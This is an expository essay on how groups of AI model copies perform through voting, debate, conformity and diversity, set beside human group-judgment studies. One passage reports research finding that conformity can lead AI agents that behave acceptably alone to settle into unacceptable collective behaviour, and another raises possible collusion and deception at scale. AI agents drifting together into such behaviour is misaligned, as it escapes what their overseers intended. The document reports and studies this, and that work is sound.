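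If debate doesn't change each copy's average accuracy, it can eliminate the benefit of voting. Suppose five copies err independently and each is right 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. But if the copies debate until they all agree, the group is right only as often as each member, which is still 60%.

The urn model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Choi and colleagues found that the average copy's accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the urn model predicts. The copies in Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic debates were much more likely to switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which doesn't fit the model. But self-correction did as well as debate in those experiments, so the improvement may not have come from anything the teammates wrote.

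Debate becomes much more useful when something favours the right answers. When Choi and colleagues froze each copy's answer as soon as it was correct, Qwen's average accuracy rose to as much as 84%, seven points more than the plain vote. This method requires knowing the answers in advance, but a reliable verifier could identify correct answers on tasks where one exists. The researchers also tried two versions without outside help. In one, copies kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, they sometimes adopted the majority answer. Both did better than ordinary debate but reached only about 76%, slightly less than the plain vote.

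### Copies that follow the majority

In a debate, both the evidence and the other copies influence a copy's answer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed the evidence in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Copies of a model chose between two meaningless letters, with half the group starting on each. One at a time, randomly selected copies saw a list of every other copy's current choice and chose again. The copies had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

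The ten models, all from 2023 or 2024, mostly followed the majority. For nine of them, the chance that a copy chose the first letter was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1+\tanh(b\,m)]$$

where m is the share of the group that supports the first letter minus the share that supports the second. The number b, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, says how strongly a copy follows the others. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

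Suppose 60% of the group supports the first letter. If b is 0.5, the next copy has only a 55% chance of choosing that letter, so the lead tends to disappear. If b is 3, the chance is 77%, and it rises to 96% once support reaches 77%. Small leads grow only when b is above 1.

Complete agreement takes more than that, because a few copies will keep choosing the other letter at random. When all the others agree, a copy dissents with a probability of about e^(−2b), where b is the majority force. A group of N copies therefore produces about N·e^(−2b) dissenters each time every copy has had a turn, which is less than one only if b is greater than half the natural logarithm of N. With a majority force of 3, up to about 400 copies could all agree. De Marzo and colleagues derived the same threshold and found that the majority force usually weakened as the group grew, so most models had a group size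 beyond which the copies would practically never all agree.

That size was about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 copies, the largest group in the study. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The limit seemed to grow exponentially with a model's score on a test of general knowledge, but this is based on fewer than ten models. There were also few simulations of the largest groups, and only one with 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo.

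Optimists can read this as evidence that large groups of copies could work together. A thousand copies writing software together need to use the same file format and the same names, but it often matters little which ones they choose. If they can agree without a manager, they need to communicate much less. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that such agents might form collectives larger than any human team. He added that the study shows only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation. The copies did not have to divide work, find out what others knew or resist a majority that was wrong.

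The tendency to follow the majority can also spread mistakes. If a thousand copies answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the first few happen to be wrong, later copies may repeat their mistake. If the copies had answered separately, the others would have outvoted those few. ScienceAlert gives the example of agents that keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. If more capable models follow majorities more closely, as they did in this experiment, better models would not necessarily solve the problem.

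How much this conformity matters depends on whether copies still conform when they have evidence of their own. Following the majority is sensible when the choice is between two meaningless letters, so the study cannot show whether the same copies would abandon a good argument because most of the group disagreed. In the debate experiments, which are better evidence on this point, correct copies gave in to a wrong majority 24% of the time on arithmetic but 60% of the time on the general questions. This suggests that conformity does most harm where copies cannot easily check an answer themselves.

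*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI safety. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that conformity alone can lead agents that behave acceptably on their own to settle into unacceptable behaviour as a group. Removing the original cause may not reverse this, because by then each agent is following all the others.

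### How group size changes what copies prefer

De Marzo and colleagues had to keep their copies from favoring one option. The models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", so the researchers used meaningless letters as the options and kept swapping them. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, directly studied what happens to such preferences as a group grows.

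Researchers have used the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions arise, to study copies of one model. Two randomly chosen copies each pick a word from a shared list and receive a reward if they pick the same one. The game then repeats with other random pairs. Each copy has access only to its own recent games and is not told that it belongs to a group. After many games, the whole group may settle on one word.

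NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that took part in the study, describes three ways a group of copies made choices that differed from what the copies preferred individually. Sometimes a slight preference for one word grew until the group chose it almost every time. Sometimes copies with no preference on their own reliably settled on one particular word. Sometimes the group settled on the word its members liked less.

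The last result sounds paradoxical, but a copy's first choice is only part of what matters. Suppose copies slightly prefer word A at the start, but give up A more readily than B after a failed match. Each failed match between the two words then tends to move the pair towards B, and over many games B can win. (This is one possible mechanism, and other habits of responding to success and failure could have the same effect.)

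Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, luck in the first few games can decide which word wins, so repeated runs may end differently. In a large group, luck averages out and the outcome depends on the model's built-in tendencies. Flint and colleagues found that the result was practically certain above some threshold size for every model and pair of words they tested, but that threshold ranged from two copies to around ten thousand. Two groups of the same model could reach opposite outcomes just because one was larger.

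A larger group removes the effect of chance but not the bias that the copies share, as in a vote on a hard question. The naming game shows that a test of one copy, or of ten, can be a poor guide to what ten thousand copies will choose. It cannot show that large groups make more mistakes, because the game has no right answer. In a statement from his university, City St George's, Flint suggests that collusion and deception might similarly depend on group size, but the experiment tested neither.

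## Which kinds of diversity help, and whether copies can acquire them

A uniform group can only achieve so much because its members have so much in common. To get more out of its copies, a laboratory has to make them differ in some way that matters for the task. If it wants to find out why a factory's batteries fail early, for example, the copies could differ in five ways.

| What differs | Example | Can copies have it? |
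|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Two copies get the same request, but their random draws come out differently | Yes |
| Information | One copy reads the temperature logs, another reads the supplier's records | Yes |
| Method | One copy simulates a battery, another compares good and bad batches | Yes, if the model knows the method or the instructions explain it |
| Role | One copy proposes a cause, another tries to refute it | Yes |
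| Training | One model learned mostly from chemistry papers, another mostly from computer code | No, because their weights differ |

Random variation helps least, since it only lets copies correct occasional slips by voting. The other four kinds of diversity can change how likely a copy is to answer a given question correctly. A copy that has seen the temperature logs may find a cause that every copy without them would miss. Roles are less dependable, because a critic that shares the proposer's misconception will probably approve the proposal. Roles should help most where errors are easier to spot than to avoid.

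If one copy writes the instructions for all the others, it will not assign methods it hasn't thought of. A model with different training may use such methods without being told to, and so may a former copy that has been trained further.

Who works next to whom can affect how well a group solves problems. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups of problem solvers. The groups did best when solvers with different abilities were mixed together. Placing solvers with similar knowledge near each other worked best in the long run, because it kept the group as a whole diverse. If this carries over to AI, a laboratory should mix methods within each team of copies and give different teams different documents.

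### The Hong–Page model

The best-known argument for diversity of method comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a team of randomly chosen solvers outperformed a team of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to resemble each other.

In their simulation, a problem is a ring of points, each with a height, and higher points are better answers. Each solver has a few step sizes. It tries them in order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none of its steps does. In a team, solvers take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped. The team is finished when no member can find a higher point.

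A ring of eight points, where point 1 follows point 8, is enough to show the effect. I chose the heights to make it appear.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 76 | 60 | 100 |

Each solver tries two of the step sizes 1, 2 and 3 in a fixed order, so there are six possible solvers. A solver's score is the average height it reaches from the eight starting points.

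| Step sizes | Gets stuck below the summit at | Average height reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Point 6 (height 76) | 94 in either order |
| 1 and 2 | Point 5 (height 80) | 90 if it tries 1 first, 92.5 if it tries 2 first |
| 2 and 3 | Point 7 (height 60) | 90 in either order |

The two best solvers both use steps 1 and 3 and differ only in which they try first. They get stuck at the same point, so as a team they still score 94. Two of the worst solvers, one that tries step 1 and then 2 and one that tries 2 and then 3, each score 90 alone. But together they use all three steps and always reach the summit.

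The relay does more than pick the better of two attempts. Starting alone from point 2, the first of these weaker solvers gets stuck at point 5 and the second at point 7. But if the second takes over at point 5, it can take three steps to the summit. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that diversity helps problem solving by combining tools in this way, rather than by providing several separate chances.

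Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the larger original simulation, with 2,000 points of random height and solvers that each had three step sizes between 1 and 12. The nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.5 as a team, and nine random ones reached 94.8. The random team did better on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. On one landscape, the nine best solvers all had steps 4 and 12, and together they had only five of the twelve step sizes, while nine random solvers would have about eleven.

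A solver in this model cannot learn a new step. If the best solver in the small example could be told to try a step of 2 whenever it got stuck, it would always reach the summit without a partner. A copy of a language model can take such an instruction. The argument for using different language models therefore supports giving copies of one language model different methods at least as much.

### Thompson's objection and the replies

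Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Page has described as being as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that it contains little more than its own assumptions. One assumption is that any number of copies of a solver do exactly as well as one copy. Another is that every solver sometimes fails when it works alone. The theorem also requires that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver can go on, so that all of them together always succeed. (The original version needed a correction about ties to guarantee this.)

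Thompson illustrates the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers, of which number 1 is the best. A team chosen by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, and a team with all six always succeeds. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of number 1, so the best fifty solvers among them are all copies of number 1. By assumption, these copies do no better together than one copy, which sometimes fails, so the random team outperforms them.

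The theorem is therefore not evidence that copies of an AI add little, because it assumes that they do. Thompson points out that this assumption rules out any sensible division of work. She writes that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people probably would not. Copies of a language model are algorithms too, but a laboratory can assign each one a different part of the job.

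Her criticism of the simulation is weaker. She argued that the random team won because it was random, since teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random team. But that measure counts how many positions in two solvers' lists differ. It would rate the two best solvers in the small example as completely different, although they know the same steps and get stuck at the same point. Grim and colleagues instead built teams, with no random selection, that together knew as many different steps as possible. These teams clearly beat the random ones, so the advantage seems to come from the range of methods a team covers. Grim and colleagues also cite a 2017 reply by Kuehn, which they think shows that most of Thompson's other objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

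Grim and colleagues also limit the result in another way. On a random landscape, a solver does well only by luck, so its success doesn't predict how it would do on the next landscape. They therefore made the landscapes smoother by setting random heights only at some points and joining those points with straight lines. Success on one landscape then carried over to others, as one would expect of real expertise. Once those points were more than about four steps apart on average, the team of the best solvers won, though only narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). The random team regained its lead when the solvers had a wider range of step sizes.

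The model can favour either diversity or ability. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated it and concluded that it gives no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. The kind of task probably matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research and reports that diversity tends to matter more for estimating quantities, and ability more for hard technical problems.

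### Two mixed agents against sixteen uniform ones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested groups of language models that varied in diversity. Each group had 2 to 16 agents, drawn from three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), that either voted or debated for four rounds. The seven sets of questions covered arithmetic, school science, formal logic, medicine, common misconceptions and two kinds of common-sense reasoning.

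They compared four levels of diversity. At the first, all agents ran the same model with the same instructions. At the second, they ran the same model, but each had its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. At the third, they ran different models without personas, and at the fourth, they had different models and different personas. The scores for the first two levels are averages over the three models.

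| Group | Agents needed to match 16 uniform ones (vote / debate) | Best average score, voting | Best average score, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 16 / 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 / 12 | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 / 4 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 / 2 | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7% by voting and 67.9% by debating, slightly more than 16 uniform agents. Personas alone added about half a point to the best score, while different models alone added about six. Since copies can have personas but not different weights, these averages suggest that most of the useful diversity was out of the copies' reach. (Another of the researchers' tables gives higher voting averages for the mixed groups, up to 81.1%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.)

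The comparison of two agents with sixteen is weaker evidence that diversity helps voting than it looks. Two voters who disagree are tied. If a coin breaks the tie, the pair is right whenever both members are right and half the time when only one is, so its accuracy equals the average of its members' accuracies. Diversity therefore cannot help a vote of two by cancelling errors, and the pair must have done well for some other reason, such as better instructions or a lucky choice of models. It could include at most two of the three models, whereas the uniform score averages all three. Two agents that debate can gain more, because one may convince the other.

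A mixture should also have to beat the best of its models, and not just their average. For formal logic, Yang and colleagues list the scores of each model separately. With 16 agents voting, the results were:

| Model | No personas | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| Mistral | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Mixture of all three | 50.0% | 54.0% |

Here the mixture beat every single model when no agent had a persona, but 16 copies of Llama with personas did as well as the mixture with personas. Copies could therefore get all of the benefit from instructions, at least on this test with this model. The mixture had a much clearer advantage in debate, scoring 53.2% with eight agents and personas, compared with 38.9% for the best single model. The scores move in steps of 0.8 points, which implies that the test has only about 126 questions.

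Personas may also help for reasons unrelated to diversity. When two copies of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, voted on formal logic questions, they got none right without personas and 36% right with them. Random guessing would get about 25% on four-option questions, so the original answers were probably in the wrong format or missing. Giving every copy the same good instruction might have fixed that. To isolate the effect of diversity, the experiment would need a group in which all the copies share the single best persona.

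*Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, the University of Michigan's announcement of the 2004 study, uses "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent and attack a problem, rather than in identity. A persona resembles an identity, so telling a copy that it is a careful logician may change its tone without changing its method. Telling it to draw up a truth table would change what it does.

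A measurement by Yang and colleagues fits this. They convert each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity between every pair. From the resulting matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, they calculate

$$K^* = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j$$

which is 1 if all the texts point in the same direction and n if n texts have nothing in common. On the school science questions, personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 in the voting groups but raised accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Different models raised K* less, to 1.25, and accuracy more, to 83.8%. Text that looks more varied is therefore not always more useful.

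Across all their experiments, accuracy correlated more strongly with K* among the agents that answered correctly (0.54) than with K* among all agents (0.39). The researchers conclude that a group needs several different routes to the right answer. This is plausible, but part of the correlation may be automatic, because a more accurate group produces more correct texts to compare, and K* can be larger when there are more texts.

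Uniform groups stopped improving at about four agents and mixed groups at about eight. Diversity raised the level groups reached, but this result does not support using thousands of agents. Yang and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to larger models or to long tasks with tools.

### When copies of the best model win

Replacing some copies of the best model with other models adds diversity but usually lowers quality. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* that the loss in quality often outweighs the gain from diversity.

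They studied a method from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), in which several models each propose an answer and another model combines the proposals into one. The 2024 version used six different models. Li and colleagues replaced these with six answers from the strongest of the six, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and kept the same model to combine them. The test consisted of everyday requests, with another AI judging whether each response was better than a reference answer. The uniform group won 65.7% of the comparisons and the mixed group 59.1%. WizardLM alone won 53.1%, while the other five models won between 25.4% and 43.9%, so most of the mixed group's proposals came from much weaker models. (The original mixed system reached 65.1% with an additional round of proposals, so mixing could nearly catch up by doing more work.)

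Li and colleagues next gave mixtures a better chance by using three small models that were each best at one subject: general knowledge, computer code or mathematics. In every subject, six answers from its specialist beat all 13 mixtures, but this approach requires knowing which specialist to use. When one model handled all three subjects, six answers from the best all-rounder averaged 59.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best mixture.

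Mixing models did not always help, even when their abilities were nearly equal. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.4% alone and Qwen2-7B scored 66.2%. Combining three answers from each gave a score of 70.7%, which was better than combining six answers from Qwen (69.0%) but slightly worse than combining six from Llama (71.3%).

To separate quality from diversity, Li and colleagues tried over 70 combinations of models and randomness settings on each of the three subjects, and fitted the equation

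$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

where t is the group's score, q is the average accuracy of its proposals and d is a measure of how varied they are. Both q and d are in standard deviations. Improving quality by one standard deviation, with diversity unchanged, raised the score by 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the subject. Improving diversity by one standard deviation, with quality unchanged, raised it by 1.4 to 2.8 points. So diversity does help, but less than quality did over the range they tested.

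How much weaker can a different model be and still be worth adding? Suppose a laboratory averages two estimates of some quantity. The first comes from its best model, and the second comes from either another copy or a different model. Let ρ_s be the correlation between the errors of two copies, ρ_d the correlation between the two models' errors, and r the size of the different model's typical error relative to the best model's. Working out the variance of each average shows that the different model is the better choice when

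$$r^2 + 2\rho_d\,r < 1 + 2\rho_s$$

If ρ_s is 0.8 and ρ_d is 0.4, the different model's errors can be up to 26% larger. If ρ_d is 0.7, they can be only 6% larger. (A laboratory could also give the weaker model less weight, which would make it useful for longer.)

Li and colleagues saw something like this when they added a second model to a group that already combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about equally good, raised accuracy by around two points, while adding a model that was five points worse lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

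This helps reconcile the two sets of results. Yang and colleagues mixed three models that were similarly good at formal logic, while the first mixture that Li and colleagues tested included several models that scored far below the best one. Li and colleagues' results offer little support for using very large numbers of copies, however. When they increased the number of answers from 6 to 30, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They expect the variety among a single model's answers to level off as the number of answers grows.

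### How different the available models are

Mixing models helps only if they make different mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran groups with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, and report that this was the only change they tried that got a group past its ceiling. However, their formula implies that a fixed set of models still has a ceiling, although a higher one.

Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It covered 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement. Models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers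 knew of no public connection between the two, but a match that close suggests there may be one.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. A laboratory that wants both quality and diversity may therefore find few good models to combine with its best one. But accurate models also have fewer errors to compare, and a disproportionate share of those may come from trick questions or questions whose official answer is wrong. Agreement on such questions doesn't necessarily mean that the models would fail together elsewhere.

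*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models answered incorrectly, out of more than 12,000 with ten options each. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong answers, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. Instead, its share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across these questions, which implies an average of about 61%. The models clearly shared mistakes, but on many of these questions they gave different wrong answers.

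Models' errors are also highly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the effective-number formula, any number of models with errors this correlated would be equivalent to at most 1.2 to 1.4 independent minds.

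That correlation overstates how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, so they would have the same error on every toss. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the events being unpredictable, and no choice of models could remove that part. Some of the models may also have seen the answers to some questions in training.

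*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that language models produce strikingly similar responses even to open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. Its main example is a request for a metaphor about time, to which the responses supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this example and found that the responses did not form two clusters. They also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

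*Artificial Hivemind* also concluded that prompting and similar methods were inadequate and that developers would have to change how they train models. If so, copies could do little to become less similar. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made responses more varied by the measures they used. That variety may be most of what a laboratory wants from copies doing creative work, such as suggesting a hundred titles for a book. For questions with a right answer, the laboratory would still have to check that the variety improves accuracy. When Yang and colleagues gave personas to copies answering science questions, accuracy hardly improved.

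## Human evidence on repeated judgments and small groups

Asking one person the same question twice is like asking two copies of an AI, because both answers come from the same brain, much as the copies' answers come from the same weights. Asking a second person is like asking a different model. Studies of repeated questions therefore show how much one mind can gain by answering the same question more than once. Groups of two to five people can do more than one person answering repeatedly, because their members can correct each other and build on each other's ideas.

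### One person, several guesses

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some participants had to make a second, different guess as soon as they had finished, and the others answered again three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Adding an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess would have, and adding one made three weeks later improved it about a third as much.

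The benefit of waiting is less certain. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a preregistered replication in which the delay did not help.

Far more data comes from the Dutch casino chain Holland Casino, where visitors guessed how many objects a large transparent container held for a share of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed about 1.2 million guesses from three such contests. About 60,000 people in each contest guessed more than once. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale because a few people guessed far too high. In 2013 the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. These differences are small compared with the differences between people. Cohen's d ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 over the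 three contests, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect.

To explain why repeated guesses bring so little, van Dolder and van den Assem split the error of each guess into three parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}$$

Here x_ij is the error of person i's j-th guess, μ is an error that the whole population shares, u_i is the person's own lasting bias, and v_ij is random noise that changes from guess to guess. Let τ² be the variance of the personal biases and σ² the variance of the noise. The expected squared error is μ² + τ² + σ²/t for the average of t guesses by one person, and μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T for the average of one guess from each of T people. Asking the same person again reduces only the noise, while asking other people also reduces the effect of personal biases. If t grows without limit, the two errors are equal when

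$$T = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

An endless series of guesses by one person is worth 1/ρ different people, which is the ceiling from the effective-number formula with ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). In the casino contests, the variance of the personal biases was about twice that of the noise, so ρ was about two-thirds and the ceiling was about 1.5 people.

| Guesses used | Number of people that one person's endless guesses are worth |
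|---|---|
| All guesses, in the order people made them | 1.59–2.06 |
| All guesses, in random order | 1.46–1.57 |
| Typically more than six days apart, in the order people made them | 1.94–2.48 |
| Typically more than six days apart, in random order | 1.65–1.75 |
| Unlimited time between guesses (estimated) | 1.75–1.99 |

The figures are higher for guesses in their original order because players got better over time. They may have thought of a better method or talked to other players, which the contest allowed. Putting the guesses in random order removes the effect of this improvement and leaves only the benefit of averaging.

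In these contests, waiting between guesses did seem to help. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was more than 0.8 when the player entered them together, but about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% for guesses entered together and by about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. However, players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

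A fresh copy of an AI model does not remember what the other copies answered. The closest human comparison is therefore a person with unlimited time between guesses, whose combined guesses are still worth less than one guess from each of two people. Copies have this independence at once, whereas van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the part of the correlation between a person's guesses that fades with time takes about eight days to halve. But over several weeks a person may also look at the container from another side or try a new way of counting. Copies with the same prompt differ only in their random draws, so they may vary less than one person does over a month. Instructions to the copies could make up for some of this, since people gain more from a second guess when researchers ask them to base it on different assumptions.

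The laboratory could also raise the randomness setting, which would increase σ² and therefore the number of minds that endless guesses are worth. But the number would rise only because each single guess got worse, and the average of endless guesses would still have an error of μ² + τ².

Repeated judgments can also help with yes-or-no decisions. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, participants did the same face-matching test three times, and combining each person's decisions improved accuracy.

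### Groups on a problem with a demonstrable answer

People who guess the number of pearls in a container can't prove whose guess is closest. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues studied groups working on a different kind of problem, where a member with the right idea can show the others that it works.

The experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as C + F, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solvers then propose a hypothesis, such as H = 1, and learn whether it is true. They try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

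Some sums are much more informative than others. If C + F = HB, then H must be 1, because two different digits never add up to more than 17. Adding all ten letters reveals even more, because the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the first letter of the answer must stand for 4 and the second for 5. Someone who thinks of this trick can explain it to the rest of the group in a sentence.

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, compared groups of two to five people with the same number of people working alone. Jarrett (2006), in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, reports 760 participants and 40 sets of comparisons, which works out to 40 groups of each size and 200 individuals. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex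 equations. Pairs did about as well as the better of two individuals. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

Groups of three beat the best of three individuals, so their members must have gained something from working together. The best of three is a demanding standard because it is what a laboratory would get from three separate copies if a verifier picked the best result.

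In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) gave 90 students the same kind of problem. Thirty students worked alone, 30 in pairs and 30 in threes. Anyone who had not solved the problem after ten trials scored 11.

| Who solved the problem | Average trials | Share that repeated an equation |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 9.7 | 60% |
| Better of two people working alone | 8.9 | – |
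| Pair | 8.9 | 53% |
| Best of three people working alone | 8.5 | – |
| Group of three | 6.7 | 20% |

Repeating an equation wastes a trial, even if the solver writes it in another form, such as F − B = A after A + B = F. All the students had a written record of their earlier equations, so the repetitions came from inattention rather than forgetting. Groups of three seem to have checked their proposals more carefully, although the difference in repetitions was not quite statistically significant and there were only ten such groups. In earlier research by Wiley on pairs, students often passively accepted what their partners said.

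Copies of an AI could get some of these benefits. When one copy finds a good trick by chance, the others can check the reasoning and adopt it, just as a group of students can. This benefit should carry over to copies better than the others in this section. It fits the arithmetic debates described earlier, in which copies switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. But copies of a model mostly know the same tricks, while three students may know different ones. And if the benefit comes from catching repeated equations, a single copy with a simple program to reject them would do as well.

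Counting trials leaves out the time that three people spent on each one. This is reasonable if each trial is an expensive laboratory experiment, but for total effort to be equal, the individuals would have needed three times as long to think.

Even on problems of this kind, groups don't always beat their best members. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four tried to work out a general rule. They matched only the second-best of four individuals at finding correct hypotheses, though they matched the best at rejecting implausible ones. Perhaps a correct rule is harder to demonstrate than an arithmetical trick, because several rules may fit the same examples.

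### Potential and losses

Groups of five might do no better than groups of three because the extra members have nothing to add. Or they might have useful ideas that the group fails to use. The psychologist Ivan Steiner distinguished between these explanations in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972):

$$\text{actual performance} = \text{potential performance} - \text{process losses}$$

A group's potential is what it could achieve if it made the best use of its members' abilities and knowledge. Groups fall short of this potential through process losses. These come from poor coordination, as when members duplicate each other's work or overlook the person who is right, and from low motivation, as when members leave the effort to others, which psychologists call social loafing. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*,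 note that interaction can also lift a group above the sum of its parts.

In 1913, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that eight people pulling on a rope together pulled a little less than four times as hard as one person, so the group lost about half its potential. This result is a standard illustration of loafing, but it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to low effort, because people who pull at slightly different moments or angles also waste force. In 1974, the psychologist Alan Ingham and his colleagues separated the two explanations by blindfolding participants and having helpers behind them only pretend to pull. Participants pulled less hard when they believed others were pulling too, even though there was nobody to coordinate with.

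Copies of an AI should lose less through low effort than human groups do, because they don't tire or resent doing more than their share. But a model trained on human writing could conceivably be less thorough when its instructions mention nine teammates. A laboratory could test this with Ingham's method, by telling a copy about teammates that don't exist.

Some coordination losses would shrink as well. Five people in a one-hour meeting have an average of twelve minutes each to speak, because only one can talk at a time. A thousand copies can all write at the same time and read each other's messages far faster than people can. But the number of pairs that might need to communicate grows roughly with the square of group size, from 10 pairs among five members to 499,500 among a thousand. If every copy reads every other copy's work, most of the computing will go into reading. Large groups of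 copies therefore need to limit who reads what, as large companies do. Copies may also fail to recognise which of them is right, as when correct copies gave in to a wrong majority in the debate experiments.

The sceptics and the optimists may both be right. In Steiner's terms, the sceptics mostly argue that a uniform group has little more potential than one member, while the optimists expect copies to have small process losses because they can communicate so easily.

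The letters-to-numbers experiments can't show whether five people failed to beat three because three already had all the useful ideas or because of process losses. In the first case, a fourth and fifth copy would be as redundant as the fourth and fifth student. If process losses were responsible, five copies with better communication might do better than three. A problem with ten letters also gives a group only so much to do, while a project with hundreds of separate parts might keep far more members busy.

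### Whether groups have an ability of their own

If organisation matters a great deal, some groups should do better than others at many different tasks even when their members are no cleverer. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested this with 699 people in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments, negotiation and other tasks.

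Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next factor for only 18%. For individual intelligence tests, the first factor typically accounts for 30–50%. When the groups then played checkers against a computer, the group factor predicted their results fairly well (a correlation of 0.52), but the average intelligence of their members did not (0.18, not statistically significant). A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor.

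Across both studies, the group factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and how evenly they shared the conversation (0.41, measured in only some groups).

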